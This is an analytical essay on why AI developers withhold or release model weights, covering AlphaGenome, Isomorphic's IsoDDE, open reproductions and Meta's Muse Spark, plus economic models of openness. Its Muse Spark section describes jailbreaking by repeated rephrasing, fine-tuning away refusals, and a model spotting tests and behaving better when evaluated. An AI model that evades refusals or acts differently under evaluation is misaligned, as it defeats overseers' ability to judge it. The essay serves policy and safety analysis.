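DeepMind released AlphaGenome's code under Apache 2.0 but restricted the weights, so the model is not open source in the usual sense, despite SiliconANGLE's headline. The terms are somewhat looser than AlphaFold 3's. Applicants get the weights as soon as they fill in a form, with no need for Google's approval, and they may pass copies to other non-commercial organisations. They may also train a new model on AlphaGenome's predictions, which AlphaFold 3's terms forbid, as long as the new model carries the same restrictions.

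| | Universities, charities and public bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Free download or API | Paid licence through Google Cloud |
| Fine-tuning | Allowed, and the result stays non-commercial | Not supported |
| The Atlas of predictions | Free website and API | Licence through Google Cloud, promised "soon" in September 2026 |

Paying customers therefore get less than academics in one respect. The commercial version is only for running the model, according to Google Cloud's product documentation, *AlphaGenome*. Customers must ask a salesperson for the price and pay for the hardware separately.

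Free access depends on who the user is as well as the purpose. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* (2025), a company may not use the weights "even if conducting non-commercial work", and a university may not use them for research on a company's behalf. Nobody may use them for clinical purposes. Google can end a user's rights at any time and require the user to delete every copy, though it would have trouble checking that the user had done so.

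The fee may protect less than it seems to, because a large drug company could probably build its own version of the model if Google charged too much. Most of the training data is public, and DeepMind reported that training a single version took four hours. The company would still have to work out many details from the paper and reproduce the second stage of distillation that the finished model needed.

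On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind added the AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains predictions for every possible single-letter change in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each could change into any of three others, so there are about 9 billion possible changes. The Atlas takes up a petabyte, more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold database, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

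DeepMind also condensed the predictions for each change into one score. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*, explains that a score of 10 puts a change among the 10% with the most impact, and 30 among the top one in a thousand. That matches a logarithmic scale, in which p is the share of changes that rank at least as high:

score = −10 × log₁₀(p)

Even a cutoff of 30 leaves about 9 million candidates across the genome, so the score is most useful for ranking the far fewer changes found in one patient. In a test on solved cases of rare disease, it ranked the disease-causing mutation among the patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an older method. In one unsolved case of epilepsy, it led researchers to a mutation whose predicted effect they then confirmed in the laboratory.

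DeepMind had let anyone use the AlphaFold database, including drug companies, but it reserved the free version of the Atlas for non-commercial users. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* mentions this difference alongside reports that giving AlphaFold away had contributed to a shake-up at DeepMind in August, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. The shake-up cannot explain the restriction on the Atlas, because DeepMind had barred commercial use of AlphaGenome from the start, more than a year earlier. The reported link between AlphaFold and the shake-up is also doubtful. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reported that two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said he was not pushed out.

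Isomorphic will need a commercial licence for the Atlas too, according to DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. Alphabet owns a large part of both companies, so Isomorphic's fee matters less to it than an outside customer's would. By then Kohli was also chief scientist of Google Cloud, which sells the licences, as Kohli and Avsec (2026) note in their shorter announcement, *AlphaGenome Atlas*. To protect Isomorphic, DeepMind had kept other companies from using AlphaFold 3, but it lets them use AlphaGenome if they pay Google.

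### Isomorphic's closed successor to AlphaFold 3

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic published a 27-page technical report on its Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) listed these results in an accompanying post:

- On the hardest part of a public test, which uses proteins and ligands unlike those in the training data, it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3.
- On 334 pairs of an antibody and its target, it made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, a leading open model.
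- It predicted how strongly a drug binds to a protein better than slow physics-based simulations, which need a measured structure to start from.
- It found places on a protein where a drug might attach, using only the protein's sequence.

The antibody ratios are less informative than they look. Boltz-2 succeeded on at most about 5% of pairs and AlphaFold 3 on at most about 43%, and they reached those rates only if IsoDDE succeeded on every pair. The figure of 19.8 therefore mostly reflects how rarely Boltz-2 met the standard.

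Isomorphic disclosed test results and the cut-off date of its training data, but not the model's design, the contents of the training data, the code or the weights. The company said the results cover only "a subset" of what the system can do. The AlphaFold 3 paper had disclosed much more, including pseudocode.

Scientists were impressed but could only guess at the method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads one of the groups that set out to rebuild AlphaFold 3, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. AlQuraishi thought its success with unfamiliar molecules meant Isomorphic had done something new, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

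Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda suggested that private data may also have helped. Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private collections of structures, and outsiders could not tell how much such data had contributed. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still getting large gains from public data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, credited a combination of computing, data and algorithms, and said the company had no plans to reveal more.

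Del Alamo's question also affects how far anyone can trust the scores. A structure counts as unfamiliar only if nothing like it was in the training data, and nobody outside Isomorphic can check that. *STORM*, a November 2026 paper about a rival method for predicting how strongly drugs bind, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons for this reason, arguing that any difference in the scores might come from the data alone.

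IsoDDE drew criticism for its secrecy, but Isomorphic had broken no journal's rules. It had published the report itself, so critics had no editors to appeal to. Its choice supports *Nature*'s 2024 argument that companies can keep their research out of journals, although Isomorphic's business alone gave it enough reason for secrecy.

That business had grown quickly. Isomorphic added Johnson & Johnson to its partners in January 2026, and in October it was seeking a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that investors had put in another $5 billion. The company had not yet begun a clinical trial. Investors were paying for what its models might produce, so publishing the models would have given away much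 of what they had bought.

### The open models and who uses them

Outsiders have kept improving their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, the June 2025 successor to Boltz-1, also predicts how strongly a drug will bind. *STORM* calls it the most widely used model of its kind that can do this.

AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University took longer to finish its version than the companies did. It released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, together with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a group at Seoul National University. An update in March 2026 added the training data and code, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training. DeepMind has not made this possible for AlphaFold 3.

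The OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group that supports the project, includes drug companies, biotechnology and software firms, universities and charities. Drug companies are therefore helping to pay for a free alternative to a model they are not allowed to use. The funding is not guaranteed, and when the consortium announced the update, it said that models of this size need continuing investment and invited more partners to join.

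The open models have not clearly caught up with AlphaFold 3. Based on its own tests, the consortium describes OpenFold3 as competitive on most kinds of molecule but weak on antibodies. An independent review, *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), finds that AlphaFold 3 still predicts structures better than the Boltz models, but that the Boltz models are more useful in other ways, including their estimates of binding strength.

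An open model has also begun to approach IsoDDE. OpenDDE, published in July 2026, equals the accuracy Isomorphic reported on several tests of structure prediction, according to its developers' paper, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). The developers took only five months and had no description of IsoDDE's method to work from. They could not tell which differences came from the design and which from the data, and they had not yet properly tested OpenDDE at predicting binding strength, one of IsoDDE's main advances. An October study, *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026), compared OpenDDE with other models, giving each the same number of attempts, a test that nobody outside Isomorphic can run on IsoDDE.

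Drug companies seem to use the open models, but most of the evidence comes from firms that sell related services. SandboxAQ, a software company, used OpenFold's work to build its own tool for predicting binding strength. Buntz (2025) reports in *OpenFold3 debuts as Apache-licensed protein co-folding model* that Apheris brings OpenFold3 into drug companies' computer systems. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says companies can fine-tune the model together on their private structures while each keeps its data on its own machines. None of these firms has shown that an open model led to a successful drug, and Isomorphic has not shown this for IsoDDE either.

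### Whether releasing AlphaFold 3 opened the field

The field was already opening to companies when DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, with three reproductions out and Boltz-1 about to appear. Boltz-1 came too soon after the release for its developers to have built it from DeepMind's code. According to the antiviral review, the AlphaFold 3 episode spurred the development of Boltz-1. Given the dates, DeepMind's decision to withhold the model must have been what spurred it.

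The terms of the release also limited its influence. They banned training similar models on AlphaFold 3's predictions, so developers of open competitors had to use other data. Boltz-2's developers trained it partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. AlphaFold 2, the public collections of measured structures and the AlphaFold 3 paper together probably helped the open models more than AlphaFold 3's weights did.

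Academics gained more from the release. They got a model that still beat the Boltz family at structure prediction a year and a half later, and they could run it as often as their computers allowed. They could also compare new models with it, including those whose developers claim to surpass it.

DeepMind may not release a successor to AlphaFold. By August 2026 it had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and some of the researchers had moved to Isomorphic. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, told Scientific American that this would not seriously reduce AlphaFold's usefulness, "because other people are now doing it, too".

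## Meta's closed Muse Spark and its open version, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, its first new language model since Llama 4. Its chief AI officer said that safety tests had shown the model to be unsuitable for open release, whereas Isomorphic Labs had kept its drug design system secret to protect a business. In October, Meta published the weights of a later version. Outsiders can check Meta's reason more closely than most developers' reasons in the earlier cases, because Meta had published its rules for deciding on releases and a long safety report on the closed model.

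### From open Llama models to a closed Muse Spark

Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's case for open models in a July 2024 essay, when the company released Llama 3.1. He argued that developers wanted models they could adapt and run themselves without depending on a single supplier. Meta could afford to provide them because it did not make its money by selling access to models. On safety, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

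Zuckerberg was more guarded a year later. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no particular model or danger, which left Meta free to open or withhold almost anything.

Meta was rebuilding its AI laboratories at the time. *Life After Llama* reports that critics had alleged that answers to standard tests had got into Llama 4's training data, which would have inflated its scores. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its own chief AI officer.

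Muse Spark, the first model from the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta offered it only through its own assistant, Meta AI, without weights and at first without an API. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. The closed release worried many developers who had built projects on the Llama models. But Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

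Over the next six months, Meta widened access to Muse Spark in steps. The dates of the hosted versions come from the software company Mixpeek.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Users of Meta AI |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Outside developers, through an API |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | The same, along with a programming agent called Muse Code |
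| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, as a download |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Outside developers, through an API |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepts the licence, as a download |

### Wang's objection and Meta's own tests

In May and June, Wang said that safety test results, notably on biological risk, made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, largely supports his account of the danger.

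Meta rates its models as moderate or lower, High, or Critical. A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by letting a small group with little training carry out complex biological work. Meta rated Muse Spark High for chemical and biological risk before any safeguards because its test scores were too good to rule this out, though Meta had not shown that the model would enable an attack. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The year before, OpenAI's gpt-oss had trailed experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

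Meta then added safeguards and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. It trained the model and set up the surrounding system to refuse dangerous requests. It also built tools to detect people who repeatedly tried to misuse the system and to track suspicious users' activity over long periods. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta's hosted system refused 98.0% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%.

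Monitoring matters even when a system refuses nearly everything. Suppose, for illustration, that it refuses each attempt with probability r, that a user rephrases a request n times, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − rⁿ

With a refusal rate r of 0.98 and n = 50 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 64%. On a hosted service, Meta has time to notice fifty questions about a biological weapon and close the account. A person with the weights can keep trying unobserved, or train the model to stop refusing.

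Meta therefore had good grounds for treating an open Muse Spark as more dangerous than a hosted one. It is less clear that the tests led Meta to launch the model closed. Meta's researchers did not test what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning Muse Spark, because they assumed "a user without access to model weights". An open release would have required such tests. Meta seems to have settled on a hosted launch before it completed the assessment, and the biological results then gave it a strong reason to keep the model closed. However, Meta also tested early versions at regular intervals during development, and it may have dropped an earlier plan for an open launch after those tests.

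Meta also tested three open-weight models, which it labelled A, B and C, on the practical steps that usually stop people from making and using such weapons. Higher scores mean more ability to help an attacker:

| Steps tested | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

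One of the open models already did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on carrying out an attack. By the marginal standard OpenAI used for gpt-oss, Muse Spark would have added little to the public risk in biology and somewhat more in chemistry. This weakens Wang's objection, which had singled out biology, but does not remove it. Muse Spark was tested before anyone had fine-tuned it for these tasks, and a model that is better overall might gain more from that training.

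Other results in the report were also reasons for caution about the refusals. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found that Muse Spark identified tests as tests more often than any other model the laboratory had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta looked for this and found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

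In April, Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower, so it was not an obstacle to release. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard hacking test, on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's rating may not apply to the model it released with open weights in October, which it had built for programming and long unsupervised tasks.

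### What Meta's rules required before an open release

Meta published an updated version of its release rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, at the April launch. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new rules as significantly more rigorous than the original. They allow the company to deploy a High model only once safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. The safeguards must be strong enough for the attackers the model is likely to face. Meta considers people who try to trick a hosted model with clever prompts, and for an open model it must also consider people who change the model by training it further.

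The framework therefore commits Meta to an extra test before it releases weights. Meta's researchers must train the model in the dangerous subject themselves and measure how capable it becomes, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta also promised to update a closed model's safety report promptly if it released the model openly.

For cybersecurity, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it does better in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and tests it on realistic networks and software. Ten attempts make the first stage sensitive. A model that solves a challenge once in eight tries on average has a chance of

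1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

of solving it within ten. Before an open release, Meta must repeat this assessment on a version it has fine-tuned to hack.

The biological threshold is looser than the 98% refusal rate might suggest. Meta says it would accept, for example, a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use a typical range of tricks. It says it may demand more of a stronger model or in a riskier setting, which an open release seems to be.

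Meta's framework gives less weight than OpenAI's marginal standard to the argument that an open model adds little to what others have already published. It counts an outcome as a catastrophe only if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI. Meta does consider comparable models, including other companies', when it assesses the remaining risk. But a model that could enable a biological attack would be rated High even if a Chinese laboratory had already released an equally dangerous one.

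In April, chief AI officer Wang and the director of alignment and risk decided whether Muse Spark met these standards. Wang was therefore explaining a judgment he had helped make, and he was also responsible for the products that would benefit from keeping the model closed.

### Muse Glimmer and the essay of 10 August

Meta returned to open models on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, according to the model card reproduced in arpecious's *Optime 30B*. It accepts text and images and can operate other software on the user's behalf. NVIDIA confirms in *Muse Glimmer* that Meta released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence.

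Glimmer was a sibling of Muse Spark, which itself stayed closed. The Oman Observer's headline about Glimmer, *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, fits Muse Spark Open better, although that model was also not Meta's most powerful by the time it came out. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised, on the day of Glimmer's release, to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks, which ended up taking a little over nine weeks.

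Zuckerberg explained the return to open releases in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", he wrote, the company would resume releasing some open models. His wording suggests that the reorganisation caused the pause. He did not mention Muse Spark's biological test results or Wang's objection to releasing it. Both explanations could be true, since a new laboratory could have been busy and worried about safety at once, but only Wang's included a claim that critics could test.

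Most of the essay is about power. Zuckerberg argues that people have different and conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone, and that safety depends on spreading the technology widely enough for people and institutions to check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases regardless of the merits, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same holds for hacking, because defenders with good AI will find and fix flaws before attackers can use them.

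The lawyer example works because the two sides' lawyers directly oppose each other. Cybersecurity is similar, at least once defenders have had time to repair their systems. Biology fits the argument much less well. A terrorist with the model needs to succeed only once, while a hospital with the same model still has to detect an outbreak and then develop, test and manufacture a treatment. Zuckerberg's answer is to control dangerous materials more tightly and approve new medicines faster. Both would help, but they depend on governments, and Meta released its model without waiting for them to act.

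Zuckerberg also thinks people may be overestimating the biological danger. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. This history is relevant evidence about motives, but weaker evidence about what will happen once more people have the ability that Meta's tests were meant to detect. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy", but Meta could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

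In the essay, Zuckerberg also announced that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He controls the company through his shares, and he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. If the directors use this power, it will be a stronger check than in April, when two executives who reported to him made the decision.

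### The model Meta opened in October

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The model can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large software project.

The open weights differ slightly from the hosted Muse Spark 1.2. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming tools, Meta gave the August model additional safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without the hosted version's filters and monitoring. The open model shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so any advantage of 1.3 must come from what Meta did after the base training. Competitors now have weights built on that same base model.

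This makes the case hard to place among the kinds of reversal. In October, Meta published a newer and probably better version of Muse Spark rather than the exact model it had launched in April, which is close to a same-model release. But Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company had recently launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that it intends to keep closed. Relative to Muse Wonder, the October release was a sibling release.

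Meta demonstrated the open model on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model would need about 1,630 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so Meta must have used a version compressed to about ten bits per weight or less. At one byte per weight, the computer has to read 42 gigabytes for each token. Apple's memory delivers 1.2 terabytes a second, so each token takes about 0.035 seconds if the two machines work in turn. This allows at most about 29 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to use comfortably. Others have compressed the model further, and Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* includes a version with about four bits per weight.

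A determined user can therefore run Muse Spark Open at home, where no hosting company can monitor it. Most people will probably use it through a host anyway. Meta named seven companies that offered the model through an API from the first day, including Together AI, Groq and Nebius.

### Whether Meta answered its own objection

Meta did not mention Wang's objection when it released the weights. It wrote that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report. It also said the extra safety training had produced strong safeguards in every risk category it measured.

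The extra training addresses part of the objection. In April, some of Muse Spark's protection came from the system around it, and an open model needs to refuse dangerous requests without that help. Muse Spark Open should now refuse a direct request for help with a weapon more often than the unprotected August model would have.

It does less about people who change the weights. On the day of the release, Meta's PyTorch team announced that TorchTitan, its training software, already supported fine-tuning the model, including by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Developers need these tools to adapt the model to their work, but an attacker can use them to remove refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2's chat model. Some safety training may be harder to undo than Llama 2's was, but Meta did not claim in its announcement that this model's is.

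The best evidence would be the test that Meta's April framework prescribed, in which the company itself trains the model on dangerous biology and measures the result. If Muse Spark Open still fell short of High after that training, Wang's objection would no longer apply. The announcement does not describe such a test. Unless the model card or the evaluation report gives the results, "met the thresholds" could mean several things.

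Meta may have found a way to make the model less capable in dangerous areas of biology, or to give it safety training that survives attempts to remove it. Either would be important for other developers of open models, who have struggled with both. Meta may instead have changed the thresholds. It used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April but judged the October release under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It may have changed only the framework's name, or it may have revised what it considers an acceptable risk. Zuckerberg had great influence over the decision, and his essay, which came between the two assessments, suggests that he thought the biological danger was easy to overstate.

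Other companies' models may also have influenced Meta. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 in July, and if attackers could already download something as useful to them as Muse Spark, Meta's release would add less risk than it would have in April. This argument would be reasonable, though Meta did not make it. Its weakness is that every developer can use it in turn to justify a release.

The change took about four months from Wang's last statements in June. Meta could have done the necessary work in that time, since OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for only a few weeks to run more tests. But on 10 August, five days after launching the hosted version, Meta had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It must have been confident by then that the model would pass, or willing to break the promise if it failed. The extra weeks could equally reflect serious safety work or ordinary delays in preparing such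 a large model for outside hardware.

### The licence and the competition

Muse Spark Open comes under a new Muse Model License, which Meta describes as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The terms include a revenue threshold for companies that host the model for others, so it is not open source by the usual definition. The smaller model, Glimmer, has an Apache 2.0 license with no such conditions.

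The threshold reflects a change in Meta's business since Llama 2. In 2023, Meta's main restriction excluded only a few giant rivals. Meta was not selling access to its models, so it had little reason to care who hosted them. In July 2026 it began selling Muse Spark through an API, and every company that hosts the open version now competes with that service. Moonshot AI, which has a similar business, had put a similar condition on Kimi K3.

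Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States. That claim excludes Chinese models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, the ones a developer choosing a free model would most want to compare with it. Limiting the claim to one country suggests that Meta's model did not lead the whole field. The French company Mistral had also released Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, to compete with the same Chinese models.

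### Spreading power, competing with China and making money

Zuckerberg's main argument for openness is that it spreads power, which is a better reason to release Meta's best model than its second-best. In the August essay, he wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Kitson points out that keeping Muse Wonder closed fits poorly with similar remarks Zuckerberg made on a podcast.

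Zuckerberg was warning mainly about models that nobody outside the laboratory can use, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Meta can offer a closed model to billions of people through its apps, often for free, as the essay promises. But people who use a hosted model don't control it. Only open weights give them both use and control, and the essay promised just "some" open weights.

Wang gave a more modest account in October. He said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. This matches Meta's behaviour. It also turns the spring's specific safety finding into a general policy, under which the decision to open a model depends on how it ranks among Meta's models as well as on its test results.

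The argument from American competitiveness fits the timing better. The Oman Observer reported that Chinese open models had become popular in developing countries such as Kenya and Uganda, and with American companies that wanted to cut their AI bills. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to be centred in the United States. He even expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and regards that as a good outcome. If the aim is for the world to build on American models, a closed Muse Spark could not achieve it, however good it was.

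Zuckerberg used the same argument to ask for changes in policy. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, includes Zuckerberg's complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. He wanted the government to loosen the limits on training data and to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation of their models. In 2023, when others wanted to copy Meta's model, Meta itself forbade people to use Llama 2's outputs to improve rival models. A company trying to catch up gains more from freedom to distil than a leading company does, so the principle now serves Meta's interest.

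Commentators mostly saw commercial motives. Jewish World Review described the closed Muse models as a turn towards proprietary products that Meta could charge for, after the Llama family had disappointed Silicon Valley. The software consultant Jeremy Daly called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" (Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*). Fortune (2026) reported that other critics derided it as fantastical.

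The commercial account explains several things that the safety account does not. Muse Spark trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on public rankings of coding, reasoning and writing, so Meta was selling it as a cheaper alternative. Chinese laboratories had already taken that approach with open models. Meta could not charge much for Muse Spark, but releasing the weights could win over developers who would otherwise have chosen Kimi K3. By October, Meta had little to lose from a release because it had a better hosted version and Muse Wonder to sell.

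Kitson suggests European law as a further motive. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption may have been an attraction for Glimmer. It is a poor explanation for Muse Spark Open, because that model's commercial conditions probably disqualify it and its abilities may count as a systemic risk.

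Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that competitors copy innovations within months, so that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after releasing it in hosted form. That is close to two months, but it may be a coincidence, since Meta had first spoken of a few weeks. Muse Wonder will be a clearer test of why Meta withholds models. If Meta opens it soon after launching a successor, protecting a commercial lead will look like the main reason. Wang's safety objection will look more like a lasting rule if Meta keeps withholding the model after it has lost its commercial value, and publishes test results that explain why.

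## When giving a model away pays better than keeping it

Software companies faced choices like Meta's over Muse Spark and Muse Wonder long before AI developers did. Economists have identified several ways a company can profit from giving valuable work away. All of them depend partly on what rivals already have, so a developer can sensibly withhold a model one year and release it the next.

### Revealing work to get help with it

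Firms that build devices such as routers often run them on embedded Linux, a version of the free operating system. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, a study with a sample of 268, found that these firms voluntarily gave much of their code back to the public project. In return, other firms helped them develop that code. The firms also had to decide which parts to hold back, because competitors could read whatever they published.

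An innovator can normally keep others from using its knowledge through secrecy or legal rights such as patents and copyright. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) use the term "selective revealing" for when an innovator gives up secrecy and voluntarily waives its legal rights. They studied component makers that gave away their drivers, the software a computer needs to use a component. The makers started doing this because customers demanded it, and some did more of it once they learned that it helped their business. Alexy, George and Salter had extended the idea in 2013, treating selective revealing as a way to influence other firms' behaviour, especially when possible partners are hard to identify or unwilling to sign a contract.

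Revealing technology can pay even when firms compete. Henkel modelled two firms that need the same two technologies, though the technologies differ in importance to each firm. When free to choose, both firms sometimes reveal their work. A rule forcing them to reveal it can also raise product quality and profits above what they would be if both firms kept everything secret.

The idea fits AI models imperfectly because, as Baidu's Robin Li has argued, people who download weights cannot send back corrections as Linux programmers do. But developers still learn from what outsiders build, and much like the Linux firms, they release some things and keep others. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but kept private the training data and code, which a competitor would need to build the next model.

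### Free models and the products sold beside them

A complement is a product that sells better when another product is cheap. Suppose a business will pay up to $10 for a task that needs both a model and computing. If the model's owner charges $6, a cloud company can charge at most $4. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge more, or keep its price at $4 and attract customers who would not have paid $10.

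Giving a model away benefits a company most when it sells something else. Meta sold advertising when it released Llama 2, and Baidu had a cloud business when it released Ernie 4.5. Commey adds that a company can gain if its model becomes a technical standard, or if the free model makes a competitor's main product cheap. Foster calls such releases "strategic market openness" and expects them to remain important because firms compete intensely for technological leadership.

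The developer benefits only if customers buy the complement from it. Any host can run a permissively licensed model, so the developer may pay for training while others collect the hosting fees. The revenue threshold in Muse Spark Open's licence limits that problem for Meta.

### Releasing a model to keep rivals out

An established company can also give a product away to discourage newcomers from entering a market. Suppose a start-up needs $50 million to build a model and expects to earn $80 million from it. If an established developer releases an equally good model for free, the start-up might expect to earn only $20 million and abandon the project. The established developer loses some sales of its cheaper services but has one fewer competitor.

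Open weights suit this strategy because the developer cannot take them back. A start-up's investors might doubt an established company's threat to cut prices, since it could raise them again later, but they can be sure that a published model will stay available. Altman followed this reasoning in his 2022 email to OpenAI's board.

Giving a model away to deter rivals works only against those that need to sell their models. It would not deter a company that earns its money from a complementary product, or a laboratory like DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. A free model can also help newcomers, who can fine-tune it instead of paying to train their own. OpenAI never carried out the 2022 plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. By the time gpt-oss appeared, several strong competitors were already publishing models.

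### Bostrom's worry about a tighter race

Before any of the developers in these cases had withheld a model, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected greater openness to be mostly good for society in the short term but was less sure about the longer term. Openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals seemed likely to help both people alive now and future generations. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could be harmful because it might narrow the gap between competitors when advanced AI arrives.

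A developer with a long lead has time for safety measures that slow it down. A developer six months ahead can spend four months on extra testing and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead would lose its lead. Bostrom feared that in a close race the winner might have to do without any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

The weight this worry deserves depends partly on whose interests count. Faster progress could benefit people alive today, but a catastrophe would also harm everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom therefore thought that someone who cares mainly about the present generation might reach a different long-term verdict from someone who counts all generations equally.

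Bostrom also noted that open research benefits the firm doing it, because original work builds "absorptive capacity", the skill to understand and use other people's discoveries. This gives a company a reason to do research and let its staff publish, but a weaker reason to release finished weights.

The concern about racing applies most to releases of leading models, since those help competitors the most. Releasing a sibling model such as gpt-oss hardly reduces its developer's lead, though it may help weaker developers catch up with one another.

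### A simple rule for one developer

A simplified calculation shows how these motives combine. Suppose exclusive control of a model earns m a month if no equally good open model exists, and nothing if one does. Let p be the chance that one does, and b the monthly benefit of releasing the model, through complements, reputation or outside help. Release pays when

m(1 − p) < b

If m is 10 and b is 3, the developer should release the model once p is above 0.7. If waiting also yields safety evidence worth 1 a month, the threshold rises to 0.8, because release is then better only when 10(1 − p) + 1 is below 3.

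The chance p rises over time as other developers catch up. If the wait for an equal open model averages L months and the chance of one appearing is the same every month, then after t months

p = 1 − e^(−t/L)

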